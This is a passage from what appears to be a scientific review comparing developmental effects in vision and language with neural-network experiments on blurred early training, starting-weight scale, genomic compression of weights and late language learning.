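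The standard explanation for these deficits is a critical period in the first months of life. Pawan Sinha's group at MIT has proposed that the cause may instead be that the child's first sight is too sharp. A newborn's sight is blurred and sharpens gradually, but a child who has surgery at six starts with much sharper vision. When only coarse shapes are visible, a viewer has to combine information from across a large area. A child who sees detail from the start can rely on small features, such as the shape of a nose, and may never learn to use the whole face. The group later broadened this idea into the "adaptive initial degradation" hypothesis, which holds that poor early input helps develop robust perception.

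The two explanations suggest different treatments. If the children missed a critical period for learning to see, surgeons should operate as early as they safely can. If the first images they saw were too sharp, they might benefit from vision that sharpens more gradually after surgery. The National Eye Institute's *NIH-funded study proposes blurry vision in babies may guide brain development* (2018) raises this possibility.

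Maurer's patients do not fit Sinha's hypothesis well. When they first saw, their acuity was that of a newborn, and it took months to reach the normal range. They therefore went through a blurred phase, though a shorter one than usual, and many still have trouble with faces as adults. The hypothesis may better explain the face deficits of children treated years later, but it would be odd if such similar deficits had quite different causes in the two groups.

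Sinha's group has tested the idea in 36 patients in India who had surgery between the ages of 5 and 23. Before surgery, one group saw worse than a newborn does, and a second group saw at least as well as one. Afterwards the two groups had similar acuity. Both became better at recognising objects, but only the second group became better at recognising faces. The hypothesis predicts this result, but so does the critical-period account, because the second group had probably been seeing some coarse shapes for years before surgery. The evidence that the groups differed was also weak, because the test that directly compared their patterns of improvement was not significant.

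### Networks trained on blurred faces

Because it would be unethical to blur babies' vision for an experiment, Vogelsang and colleagues (2018) used neural networks instead. In *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, they trained networks to recognise faces, varying the order of blurred and clear pictures. According to the National Eye Institute, blurred pictures led the network's early units to respond to patterns spread over a larger area, and the units kept doing so after the pictures became clear. Even a short blurred phase was enough to produce this effect. Networks that went from blurred to clear pictures performed best overall, followed by those that saw the same pictures in the opposite order, and then those that saw only clear pictures.

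That ranking depends on including blurred pictures in the test. Katzhendler and Weinshall repeated the experiment in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima* and got similar results, but pointed out that the network trained only on clear pictures did better than the blurred-to-clear network on clear pictures alone. It scored lower overall because it had never trained on blurred ones.

They therefore added a fifth network, which saw a mix of blurred and clear pictures throughout its 500 epochs. It was more accurate than the blurred-to-clear network at every level of blur. They then trained two networks on the same mix for 500 epochs, but first gave one of them 250 epochs of blurred pictures. The network with the extra training ended up less accurate. This is their most informative comparison, because the two networks had identical training after the blurred phase, so the blur itself must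 have lowered the accuracy.

The original test can be defended on the grounds that adults do need to recognise faces at low resolution, for example from far away. Katzhendler and Weinshall replied that a distant face is small rather than blurred. When they shrank the test pictures instead of blurring them, the clear-only network beat the blurred-to-clear one at every size. To check whether the larger patterns learned from blur were useful for other tasks, they also trained a simple classifier to use each network's learned features on new faces, indoor scenes and flowers. The features from clear-only training worked better, although the gap on new faces was smaller when the blur was milder.

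The paper's title refers to local minima, which are settings of the weights that no small change can improve. The accuracy scores don't establish that the networks were stuck in one rather than learning slowly.

The criticism also appeared as a letter, *Potential upside of high initial visual acuity?* (2019), in the journal that had published the original study. Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues replied in the same issue with *Response to Katzhendler and Weinshall* (2019), maintaining that initially degraded vision may be adaptive. In a 2025 paper, however, members of Sinha's group acknowledge the critics' narrower point that mixing levels of blur can work better than a strict developmental order.

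The networks' advantage also probably does not correspond to what the patients lack. The networks that started with blurred images were better at recognising blurred faces, but the Canadian patients have trouble with ordinary photographs. On clear pictures, the networks that never saw blur did best.

### Objects, and learning rates that fall

Blurred-to-clear training helps less with objects than with faces. Jang and Tong reported in 2021 that networks trained in this order could recognise faces across a range of blur, but largely lost the ability to recognise other blurred objects as training moved on to clear images. The later training overwrote the early learning, as in catastrophic forgetting. A brain might avoid this by becoming less plastic with age, so that the effects of early blurred vision last.

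Marin Vogelsang, Lukas Vogelsang and Sinha tested this possibility in *Computationally Probing the Role of Time‐Limited Neuronal Plasticity in Early Visual Development*, published in November 2025. They trained AlexNet, an image classifier with eight layers of weights, on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Each network trained for 100 epochs in one of four orders: clear throughout, blurred throughout, blurred then clear, or clear then blurred. The switch came after epoch 50, when the team also cut the learning rate to a tenth or a hundredth of its starting value to imitate declining plasticity.

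With a constant learning rate, the blurred-to-clear networks did best across clear and blurred images, though they were far from equally good at both. Cutting the learning rate added at most 6 percentage points, mainly on blurred images. Some of that gain may not come from preserving early learning, because the clear-to-blurred networks also improved a little on blurred images, which they had seen most recently, when the rate fell. The benefits were smaller in a ResNet. It made little difference exactly when the rate fell, or whether the blur faded gradually or stopped at once.

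The team also examined the 96 small filters in AlexNet's first layer, each of which responds to a simple pattern such as an edge. After the learning rate fell, 57 of them were tuned to coarser patterns than in a network with a constant rate. If the change in rate had no effect, we would expect about 48, so this is weak evidence that a lower rate preserves the coarse filters. The evidence was much stronger in a parallel experiment where networks saw grey images first and colour images later. There, 86 of the 96 filters were less sensitive to colour when the rate had fallen.

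### From grey to colour

Newborns see little colour, and their colour vision improves over the following months. A child who gains sight late skips this phase too. In 2024 Marin Vogelsang, Lukas Vogelsang, Gupta and colleagues reported in *Science* that ten children who had gained sight late did worse at recognising pictures without colour. In the team's simulations, networks that began with grey images coped better when colours later changed or disappeared. The researchers suggested that children who see colour as soon as they gain sight come to depend on it, whereas newborns must first learn from light and dark.

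A Bayesian reanalysis in 2025, which weighed how strongly the data supported each hypothesis, found no evidence that these children relied more on colour. A test of ten patients could easily miss a real effect, but ten is also too few to support the theory on their own. The simulations provide firmer evidence, though they don't show that the order of training matters much. In the November 2025 experiments, networks that saw only grey images also did well on colour ones, which suggests that having trained on grey images at all is what matters for recognising objects.

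Starting with poor images does have a lasting effect inside a network. Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025), in *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, trained networks for 100 epochs on blurred grey images and then for 100 on clear colour ones. Many first-layer filters stayed coarse and insensitive to colour, like one of the two main types of cell in the early visual pathway. The networks also relied more on shape. Given a picture of a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, they were more likely to answer "cat" than networks trained only on clear colour images, which tend to rely on texture. Removing fewer than a quarter of the filters, starting with those least sensitive to colour, eliminated this preference for shape.

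This result held in five runs with different starting weights and in several variants of the network. It is probably the best evidence for the hypothesis, because people also tend to classify objects by shape. But the comparison networks never saw a degraded image. Networks trained on a mixture of blurred and clear images also show a stronger preference for shape, so the experiment doesn't show that the degraded images have to come first. In similar work on video, Vogelsang (2025) found that networks first trained on footage blurred across time kept combining information over longer stretches after the footage became clear.

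### When early blur helps and when it does harm

These results seem to contradict those of Achille and colleagues, who found that early blur did lasting damage to their networks. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers tested.

| Experiment | Early blur | Test images | Effect of early blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achille and colleagues | Constant, past epoch 40 to 60 | Clear | Lasting harm |
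| Katzhendler and Weinshall | Constant, 250 epochs | Clear | Harm |
| Katzhendler and Weinshall | Constant, 250 epochs | Clear to very blurred | Better than clear-only training, worse than mixed |
| Vogelsang, Vogelsang and Sinha | Constant, 50 epochs | Clear and blurred | Best of four orders, but no mixed training |

A network trained first on blurred images learns coarse patterns and keeps some of them. These patterns are useful if the test includes blurred images, but if all the test images are clear, they may take the place of finer patterns that would have worked better. So whether this lasting effect counts as robustness or damage can depend on the test images.

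The effects of changing the learning rate fit this account. In the November 2025 simulations, lowering the rate helped networks keep what they had learned from blurred images, so they scored slightly higher on such images. In the blur experiments that Pawlak repeated, a falling rate also preserved early learning, but the networks were tested on clear images, so they scored worse. Raising the rate again let them replace much of what they had learned. Whether a decline in plasticity helps a learner therefore depends on whether its early experience resembles what it will face later.

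The length and strength of the blur also matter. Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023), in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, found a benefit from early blur that the choice of test images doesn't seem to explain. They trained a ResNet on more than 500 everyday categories, such as "dog" and "truck", with blur that faded to nothing over the first 50 epochs. On grey images, these networks became more accurate than networks trained without blur. They stayed more accurate when the team fine-tuned both groups on clear ImageNet images, including on fine distinctions such as dog breeds.

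Jinsi and colleagues think that blur hides details that vary within a category, such as surface texture, and so draws attention to overall shape. Blur had little or no benefit with colour images, perhaps because the networks could use colour instead. The benefit was also less apparent when a scheduler adjusted the learning rate during training. The team suspects that the scheduler made learning so efficient that blur had little left to improve.

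If blur is mild and soon fades while the learning rate stays high, a network has plenty of opportunity to learn fine detail afterwards. Achille and colleagues' networks had much less opportunity, because their blur stayed at full strength for dozens of epochs while the learning rate fell. The experiments also used different images and networks, so they can't show how much each factor contributes. But Katzhendler and Weinshall's comparison of two networks with identical later training shows that a long phase of heavy blur can be worse than no blurred phase, even when blurred images remain part of the training and the test.

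## Starting weights in networks and inborn wiring in brains

In the blur experiments, researchers varied the data a network was trained on first and set its starting weights at random. Other experiments keep the data fixed and vary the starting weights. Engineers usually draw these weights at random from a bell curve centred on zero. The width of the curve, called the starting scale, affects how the network learns. A network with large starting weights can fit its training data while its internal features, the patterns its units respond to, barely change, which researchers call lazy learning. A network with small starting weights has to build new features to fit the data, which they call rich learning.

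### Why large weights make learning lazy

Suppose two copies of the two-weight network receive the same input x, and the combined output is the first copy's output minus the second's, (ab − cd)x. All four weights start at the same value s, so the combined output starts at zero. The target output is x. With very small training steps, a stays equal to b, c stays equal to d, and the product ac keeps its starting value s². Training ends when a² − c² = 1.

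| Starting value s | a and b at the end | c and d at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.025 | 9.975 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Both networks learn the right answer. In the first, every weight changes by only 0.25%, because a tiny change in *a* has a large effect once it is multiplied by *b*. In the second, one copy grows tenfold and the other shrinks to a tenth of its size, so the network's output comes to depend mostly on the copy that grew.

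*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) coined the term "lazy training" for a network behaving like its linearisation, the straight-line approximation to its output around the starting weights. Almost any network can learn this way if its output starts near zero and its scale is large enough. Lazy learning can be fast, but it relies mostly on the random features the network started with, which may work poorly on new examples. According to *Demystifying Lazy Training of Neural Networks from a Macroscopic Viewpoint* (2024), Mehta and colleagues found that raising the starting scale can make networks less accurate on data they haven't seen.

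### Networks that differ only in starting scale

The size of this effect in a realistic network depends heavily on the training method. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 using 25 starting scales (σ) from 0.1 to 2.5, with ten random seeds for each. The standard deviation of a unit's starting weights is σ divided by the square root of its number of inputs, so σ = 1 is an ordinary choice.

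With plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 images, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. It was 67.5% at σ = 1, so the harm was not limited to extreme starting weights. Average training accuracy was at least 99.5% at every scale, so the problem could not be detected from training accuracy alone.

The gap hardly changed when the team trained networks at five of the scales for 5,000 epochs instead of 300, with one seed each, so short training does not explain it either.

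Das and colleagues call this dependence initialisation memory. If A(σ) is the average test accuracy over seeds for networks that start at scale σ, then

memory = (largest A(σ)) − (smallest A(σ)).

Here the memory is about 26.5 percentage points. The number applies to the whole training recipe, including the rule for choosing which checkpoint to test. This study tests the checkpoint with the lowest loss on a separate set of validation images.

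Under the same conditions, memory was only 4.3 points with Adam, 4.7 with AdamW and 4.0 with Muon, two related optimisers. Low memory does not guarantee high accuracy. In one comparison with batches of 16, Adam scored between 82.6% and 84.1% across the five starting scales, while plain gradient descent reached 88.1% from the smallest. The checkpoint rule explains much of that shortfall, because Adam's validation loss was lowest after about six epochs but its validation accuracy kept rising to about 88%.

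Plain gradient descent can also stop depending on the scale of the starting weights if the training recipe changes. The table gives test accuracy, in percent, with batches of 128.

| Training recipe | From σ = 0.1 | From σ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.001 | 85.0 | 58.6 |
| Learning rate 0.01 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
| Learning rate 0.1 | 84.1 | 77.2 |
| Learning rate 0.01, weight decay 0.001 | 88.4 | 71.1 |
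| Learning rate 0.01, weight decay 0.005 | 89.1 | 88.2 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 86.9 | 84.5 |
| Standard ResNet recipe | 94.2 | 94.2 |

The standard recipe combines a learning rate of 0.1 with weight decay, momentum and augmentation. Momentum carries part of each step over into the next, and augmentation randomly flips and shifts the training images. The recipe gave the highest accuracy in the study and left no gap, but the team tested it only at the two extreme scales. It was also unstable with batches of 16, and some runs nearly broke down in the first epoch.

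Das and colleagues conclude that there is little point in designing starting weights to improve final accuracy if the training recipe will erase the advantage. Starting weights still affect whether a deep network trains at all. A 56-layer ResNet that started at σ = 2.5 under the low-rate recipe classified only 61% of its *training* images correctly, and 47% of the test images.

The low learning rate probably causes much of the harm. This ResNet rescales its layers' outputs, so larger weights lower its effective learning rate. Raising σ from 0.1 to 2.5 makes the weights 25 times larger and cuts the effective rate to about 1/625. The network may then fit its training images after only a small relative change in its weights, which is called lazy learning. Das and colleagues didn't measure how much the features changed, but they found that larger starting weights led to larger final weights under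 low-rate gradient descent. Under Adam, the final sizes moved towards a common range.

### How fast the start fades

Epochs are a poor measure of how much of its start a network has lost. Das and colleagues propose three "clocks" instead, one for each process that erases the start. If η is the learning rate at each step, b the batch size and λ the strength of weight decay, the clocks are

T_SGD = (1/b) Σ η²,  T_L2 = λ Σ η  and  T_adapt = Σ η,

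where Σ means adding up over all the steps. T_SGD applies to plain gradient descent, T_L2 to weight decay, and T_adapt to Adam and its relatives.

The reasoning comes from linear networks. In the two-weight network, infinitely small steps preserve the difference a² − b². A step of ordinary size multiplies it by 1 − (ηr)², where r is the remaining error. At η = 0.001 and r = 1, each step removes a millionth of the difference, and less as the error shrinks. Random variation between batches keeps some error in the steps, but larger batches vary less, so T_SGD divides by b. Weight decay shrinks the difference much faster, multiplying it by e^(−2T_L2), so about 14% is left when T_L2 reaches 1. Adam rescales each weight's slope separately, which changes the difference in proportion to η instead of η².

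These formulas explain why 5,000 epochs made no difference. If we ignore the gradual fall in the learning rate, T_SGD reaches about 0.0007 in the 300-epoch runs with batches of 128, and only 0.012 in the 5,000-epoch runs. With a rate of 0.01 and batches of 16, it reaches 4.7 in 300 epochs. Raising the rate to 0.01 with batches of 16 cut the memory from 22.8 points to 9.7. By the same formula, the original low-rate runs would need about two million epochs to reach 4.7. If the formula holds that far, those runs are learning extremely slowly rather than permanently stuck.

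T_L2 also implies that a low learning rate with strong weight decay should erase as much as a high rate with weak decay, which the experiments can test. With batches of 128, T_L2 is 0.94 both for a rate of 0.001 with decay of 0.01 and for a rate of 0.01 with decay of 0.001. These settings left gaps of 18.5 and 17.4 points, respectively. When T_L2 was 4.7, the gap was less than one point. Most of these results come from a single seed, but the agreement is good. The team presents the clocks as a way to organise its results, since no one has proved that they hold for ResNets.

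The evidence covers one kind of network, one set of small photographs and one property of the starting weights. The measure averages over seeds, so it leaves out differences between networks that start at the same scale. Even with a memory of zero, networks may reach the same accuracy in different ways internally.

### Starting from memorised nonsense

An earlier experiment used deliberately harmful starting weights. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) made several copies of each training image, blacked out a random part of each copy and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network on these copies until it had memorised the labels, which is the only way to fit random labels, and then trained it on the original images with the correct labels. The table gives test accuracy, in percent, for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10.

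| Training on the correct labels | Random start | Start from memorised labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 84.8 | 56.0 |
| Weight decay | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| Augmentation | 93.4 | 89.4 |
| Momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| All three | 95.3 | 95.3 |

Under plain gradient descent, both networks learned to classify every training image correctly in about the same time. The network that had memorised random labels had therefore reached a global minimum, a setting of the weights that makes the training loss as low as possible, but those weights worked badly on new images. On the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, accuracy on new images was as much as 40 points lower.

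Achille and colleagues found that networks recovered quickly after training with shuffled class labels. The difference may be that each class always got the same wrong label. A network that learns to call every cat a truck still has to learn what cats look like, whereas training with a random label for each picture rewards memorising individual pictures.

Liu and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved while the networks learned the correct labels, divided by the size of the final weights. Under plain gradient descent, the ResNet moved about 0.9 from a random start but only 0.2 from the memorised one. The memorised weights changed just enough to fit the correct labels. With all three additions, the network moved 12.4 from the memorised start. A ratio that high means the memorised weights were at least 11 times as large as the final ones, so most of the movement was shrinkage.

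Momentum repaired nearly all the damage without any weight decay, so shrinkage can't be the whole explanation. When successive slopes agree, the amount of momentum used here makes steps about ten times larger. Das and colleagues found that adding momentum at a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 16 reduced the gap to 10.9 points, close to the 9.7 points they got by raising the rate tenfold. Liu and colleagues used a starting rate of 0.1, so momentum made their steps very large. They acknowledge that an unusually large learning rate might also let a network recover from a bad start, as Pawlak later found when he reset the rate after blurred training.

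### What a genome can specify

Brains start with structured rather than random wiring. Spiders can hunt as soon as they hatch, a colt can walk within hours, and rats avoid the smell of fox urine without learning to. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) argues from such cases that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning during life. An animal that functions well at birth is more likely to survive to reproduce. Learning is still worthwhile for things evolution can't prepare an animal for, such as where the fruit trees are in a particular forest.

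But the genome cannot store this wiring as a list of connections. The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ in all. Specifying one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so the full list would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome holds at most about 1 GB, or 8 × 10⁹ bits, which is several hundred thousand times too little. A full list could fit only for a very small nervous system, such as that of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Zador concludes that in larger animals the genome must contain rules for wiring the brain, and he calls this limit on the genome's capacity the genomic bottleneck.

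The capacity argument shows that the wiring must be compressible if it is inborn, but the evidence for how much of it is inborn comes from behaviour. Zador also points out that inborn wiring often prepares an animal to learn. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them, but have to learn to recognise individuals.

Zador describes learning as two loops, in which evolution adjusts the genome over generations and experience adjusts the brain within a lifetime. A network that starts from random weights has to get from training what an animal gets from both loops, so comparing its training with a child's learning is misleading. Fine-tuning a pretrained network is a closer match, but it usually passes on most or all of the weights, while an animal inherits only what its genome can encode.

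### Networks that start from a small genome

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a small set of rules can produce a network that works before any training. They gave every unit in a large network a binary label. A much smaller network, representing the genome, takes the labels of two units and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The team trained the large network briefly, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, used the small one to generate a new large network, and repeated the cycle hundreds of times.

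A "genome" of 1,973 numbers was enough to generate the 636,010 parameters of a network that reads handwritten digits. With no further training, the network got 94% of new digits right, compared with 10% for guessing and about 98% for a fully trained network. On the CIFAR-10 image set, a network generated from a genome 92 times smaller got 76% of images right before further training, compared with 89% after full training.

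On the task that had shaped them, the generated networks started further along the same accuracy curve as a randomly started network, but they did not learn any faster. On new tasks, the results depended on which layers the network inherited. When the team moved from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers and passed on only the first two layers, networks with compressed layers learned faster than those with directly copied ones. Inheriting the last two layers made learning slower than a random start. A network with inborn knowledge of digits was also somewhat slower than a random one at learning to recognise clothes. This is negative transfer, in which a first task worsens learning of a second, and here the starting weights alone cause it.

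Compression can also remove odd solutions. A simulated cheetah that learned from random weights often moved by tumbling or sliding on its back, while compressed networks ran normally. When the team increased gravity by half, the compressed networks adapted faster than uncompressed networks that had already learned to move. Compression also seems to keep later additions to a network simple. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that in a network that gained a module for each new task, directly trained weights were most complex in the newest modules, while weights generated from a genome stayed simple throughout.

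Shuvaev and colleagues do not present their method as realistic biology. Changes that the large network learns go straight back into its genome, whereas an animal's offspring don't inherit what it learned. The experiments show that a genome can produce a working network hundreds of times its size, but the gap between the human genome and a full list of the brain's wiring is far larger.

### Putting a prior into the starting weights

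Starting weights can also contain knowledge about how to learn. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) wanted a network that could learn a simple artificial language from a handful of examples, as some Bayesian programs can. Each language is a set of strings that follow a rule, such as the set AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. Their Bayesian prior gives more probability to languages with shorter rules.

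They used meta-learning to transfer this preference to a network. They sampled a language from the prior, trained a temporary copy of the network on some of its strings, and tested the copy on others. They then adjusted the original network's weights so that the next copy would learn better from the same amount of training. After about 25,000 rounds, those weights became the starting weights for learning new languages.

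On 56 languages held back from this process, the network needed about as many examples as the Bayesian program. An otherwise identical network with ordinary starting weights needed about ten times as many. Both networks learned each new language by the same procedure, so the starting weights must account for the difference. McCoy and Griffiths don't claim that people acquire their biases through meta-learning, or that brains store those biases as initial connection strengths.

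However, starting weights differ from a true prior. In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) point out that starting weights only determine where training begins, while a Bayesian weighs the prior against the data for as long as learning lasts. McCoy and Griffiths had trained their networks on small samples for 6 to 15 epochs. When Well and colleagues continued for about 55 epochs, the networks overfitted. They matched the training strings more closely but did worse on new ones. Repeated training on the same ten strings keeps moving a network's weights away from their start, even though the repetition gives a Bayesian no new evidence.

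The networks' scores also overstated what they had learned. In one language, every string is a run of As followed by an equal number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with up to 16 As, the network correctly predicted where strings with up to 38 As should end. For longer strings, it predicted the end too early. The Bayesian program had learned the exact rule, which works for any length. The original test didn't reveal this difference because it included only each language's 25 most frequent strings, many of which were in the training data. The starting weights help a network learn quickly from few examples, but they don't guarantee that it learns the rule.

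### Activity before sight

Along with the genome's rules, activity in the retina helps prepare the brain before an animal can see. Retinal cells fire in bursts that spread across the retina in waves. *A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves* describes three stages of these waves in mice. The first begins a few days before birth. The second covers roughly the first ten days of life, with about one wave a minute, and the third lasts from then until about the time the eyes open, at two weeks.

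These waves carry information about the layout of the retina, because neighbouring cells fire together. According to *An Evolutionarily Conserved Mechanism for Activity-Dependent Visual Circuit Development*, recordings in living mice showed waves with the same pattern in one of the retina's main targets in the midbrain. *Retinal waves are likely to instruct the formation of eye-specific retinogeniculate projections* (Feller, 2009) reviews experiments in which disrupting the waves prevented the two eyes' connections from separating properly in the area that relays signals from the eye to the cortex.

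The waves matter for some of the retina's properties but not others. *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity* reports that mice lacking the second-stage waves almost completely lose the retina's ability to signal the direction of horizontal motion, while mice raised without visual experience largely keep it. *Development and organization of the retinal orientation selectivity map* finds that retinal cells come to prefer lines at particular angles even without normal waves or visual experience.

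Seeing too early can cause lasting abnormalities in the visual cortex. In *Premature vision drives aberrant development of response properties in primary visual cortex*, Griswold and Van Hooser (2025) opened the eyes of young ferrets early and examined the cortex after the critical period for eye closure had ended. Many cells responded abnormally to how fast an image flickered, and the cortex was much more active without any stimulus. The cells' preference for particular angles and directions was, if anything, slightly stronger. The order of activity and experience therefore had lasting effects, though the study didn't test how well the ferrets could see.

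Retinal waves can also serve as training data for networks. In *Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry* (2023), networks trained first on films of real waves were better than randomly started ones at recognising objects that had moved within the image, but only slightly better at ordinary image classification. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) trained networks on 160,000 simulated images of waves, with settings taken from recordings in chicks, and reported that the networks were organised like newborn visual systems. Both studies suggest that the waves contain useful structure that a network can learn before training on photographs.

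### What counts as a brain's starting weights

A network's starting weights are those it has just before the first training step, but brain development has no equally definite starting point. At conception there is a genome but no connections. At birth, a mouse has yet to undergo most of its retinal waves, while primates have already finished this phase. For vision, the closest match to starting weights is probably the wiring when the animal first sees. By then the waves have already changed connections through activity, so on this view they are a kind of pretraining on data that the retina produces.

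Besides setting connection strengths, the genome also influences which cells exist, how they change with experience and when they become less plastic. In a network, engineers set these separately, as the architecture, the training rule and the learning-rate schedule. The starting scale that Das and colleagues varied also has no obvious counterpart in a brain. Their results are therefore poor evidence about whether experience overrides inborn wiring.

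A closer biological test is to give animals with different inborn wiring the same upbringing. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. Zador describes experiments in which mothers of one species raised the young of another, and the young still dug burrows like those of their biological parents. But a foster mother doesn't train her young to dig as she does, so the experiments don't show whether stronger or more direct experience could have erased the inborn difference.

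## Learning a second language late: people and language models

The language a person speaks depends far more on upbringing than a deer mouse's burrow does. A child adopted into another country grows up speaking the new family's language and may lose their first language completely.

Researchers often discuss three effects of age on language learning and retention together as a "critical period", though the effects may not share a cause. People who start a second language as adults usually end up with a weaker grasp of its grammar than people who start as children. Deaf children who have no access to a language they can fully perceive until school age or later have lasting difficulty with the first one they learn. People who stop using their first language in childhood may forget it, whereas adults who emigrate rarely forget theirs entirely.

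### Starting a second language

In 1989, Jacqueline Johnson and Elissa Newport reported a study in which Korean and Chinese speakers who had moved to the United States judged whether English sentences were grammatical. Among those who first encountered English before the age of 16, scores fell steeply with starting age, with a correlation of −0.87 (−1 would be a perfect straight-line fall). Among those who started later, the correlation was only −0.16. The critical period for learning a language seemed to end in the mid-teens, after which starting age hardly mattered.

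Johnson and Newport's study had only 69 participants. Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker (2018), in *A critical period for second language acquisition*, analysed 669,498 people's answers to an online grammar quiz. When they repeatedly drew 69 people at random from their data, the results varied so much that Johnson and Newport's contrast could easily have been chance. The larger the sample, the less likely a substantial difference between the two correlations became. Vanhove (2013), in *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition*, had already reanalysed two other datasets and found that the age patterns a critical period predicts were not consistent across languages.

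Most such studies compare people's final level with the age at which they started, and that comparison can't show when the ability to learn declines. Suppose the ability collapses at 15 and mastering a language takes ten years. Anyone who starts after the age of five then runs out of time, so final levels begin to fall from a starting age of five, although nothing changes in the learner until 15. Hartshorne and colleagues therefore modelled a person's knowledge of grammar, g, as

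g = 1 − e^(−A),

where A is the learning rate added up over the years since the person first met English, with a discount for people who encounter less of it. While the rate is constant, the learner picks up the same share of the remaining grammar each year. In the best-fitting version, the rate stayed constant until the age of 17.4 and then declined. This version accounted for 89% of the variation in the performance curves, against 66% for a rate that never changed.

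Learning also took longer than most researchers had assumed, since even native speakers kept improving until about age 30. People therefore had to start by age 10 to 12 to reach a native level. Among 11,371 people who had learned English mainly in English-speaking countries and had at least 30 years' experience, final scores were nearly the same for all starting ages up to 12. For later starters, scores were lower by about 0.07 standard deviations per year of delay.

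The age of 17.4 is disputed. Van der Slik, Schepens and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the same data in *Critical Period Claim Revisited* and rejected a single sharp cut-off for all learners. When they fitted different types of learner separately, they found that a continuous decline matched the data better than a sharp cut-off for monolinguals, bilinguals and people immersed in English early.

Chen and Hartshorne (2021), in *More evidence from over 1.1 million subjects*, expanded the sample to 1,131,401 people, weighted questions by difficulty and allowed the learning-rate curve to take more shapes. They again found a drop in learning rate at about age 18, with 95% confidence intervals that ran from 17.0 to 19.4 across four versions of the analysis. These intervals show how precisely the data determine the age if one curve describes everybody, but they aren't evidence that one does.

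The number of late learners who count as native-like also depends on which native speakers they are compared with. *Is Adult Second Language Acquisition Defective?* compares two groups of native English speakers on a test of matching sentences to pictures. The normal range was 83 to 100 in a group that reflected the education levels of the British population, and 89 to 100 in a more educated group. A late learner who scored 85 would therefore be within the native range for the first group but below it for the second.

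### A late first language, and a lost one

Many deaf children have hearing parents who don't sign, so they first meet a sign language at school. *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills* describes a study of 30 deaf adults who had used American Sign Language daily for at least 30 years. All of them understood its basic word order almost perfectly. But those who first met it after age 12 had trouble with morphology (the changes in a sign's form that carry grammatical meaning) and left out parts that the grammar requires. Even those who began between four and six scored lower on morphology than people who had signed from birth with deaf parents.

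*Argument ordering in simple sentences* reports that the age at which people acquire a first language affects even how they order subject and object. According to *Effects of Age-of-Acquisition on Proficiency in Polish Sign Language*, one study found that later learners of American Sign Language accepted more ungrammatical sentences, with more errors on complex structures, but another found no robust effect of age.

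Already having another language seems to affect how well people learn a sign language late. Cormier, Schembri and colleagues (2012), in *First language acquisition differs from second language acquisition in prelingually deaf signers*, tested deaf users of British Sign Language. Their judgements of its grammar were less accurate the later they had started learning it, up to about age eight. Starting later than that made no further difference. The team thinks that those who started after eight had acquired English as a first language and used it to help them learn to sign.

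Learning a first language late may also affect a second one. *The influence of language deprivation in early childhood on L2 processing* compared deaf people who had signed from birth with deaf people who learned to sign only when they started school. Both groups learned written German at about the same age. Their brains' electrical responses to errors of meaning were similar, but their responses to grammatical errors were distributed differently over the scalp.

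The best-known evidence on losing a first language comes from Christophe Pallier and colleagues, who studied adults born in Korea and adopted by French families before the age of ten. Even those who had lived in Korea for as long as eight years did poorly at recognising Korean words, sentences and fragments of speech.

Such tests may miss some of what remains of a first language. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) review studies in which Korean-born adults raised in Sweden and the Netherlands relearned Korean speech sounds unusually fast. People adopted from China into French-speaking families also had brain activity more like that of Mandarin speakers than that of people who had only ever spoken French. However, the adoptees in Sweden did worse than other Swedish learners of Korean at judging Korean grammar.

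### Maturation or entrenchment

Some explanations attribute these effects to maturation, in which the brain becomes less plastic on a schedule that doesn't depend on experience. Some versions involve general changes, such as the pruning of connections. In others, children have a specialised ability to acquire language and later lose it.

The rival explanation is entrenchment, in which learning itself makes a system harder to change. Andrew Ellis and Matthew Lambon Ralph argued for this in 2000 from simulations of small neural networks. Each unit's output, a, lies between 0 and 1 and starts near the middle of that range. Training pushes outputs towards the extremes, where units respond little to correction. Under a squared-error loss, the slope at a standard S-shaped output unit is (a − y) × a(1 − a), where y is the right answer. If the right answer is 0, an output of 0.5 gives a slope of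 0.125. An output of 0.99 has nearly twice the error but gives a slope of only 0.0098, about a thirteenth as large. Mark Seidenberg and Jason Zevin call this a "paradox of success", because the learning that makes a network good at a task also makes it less plastic.

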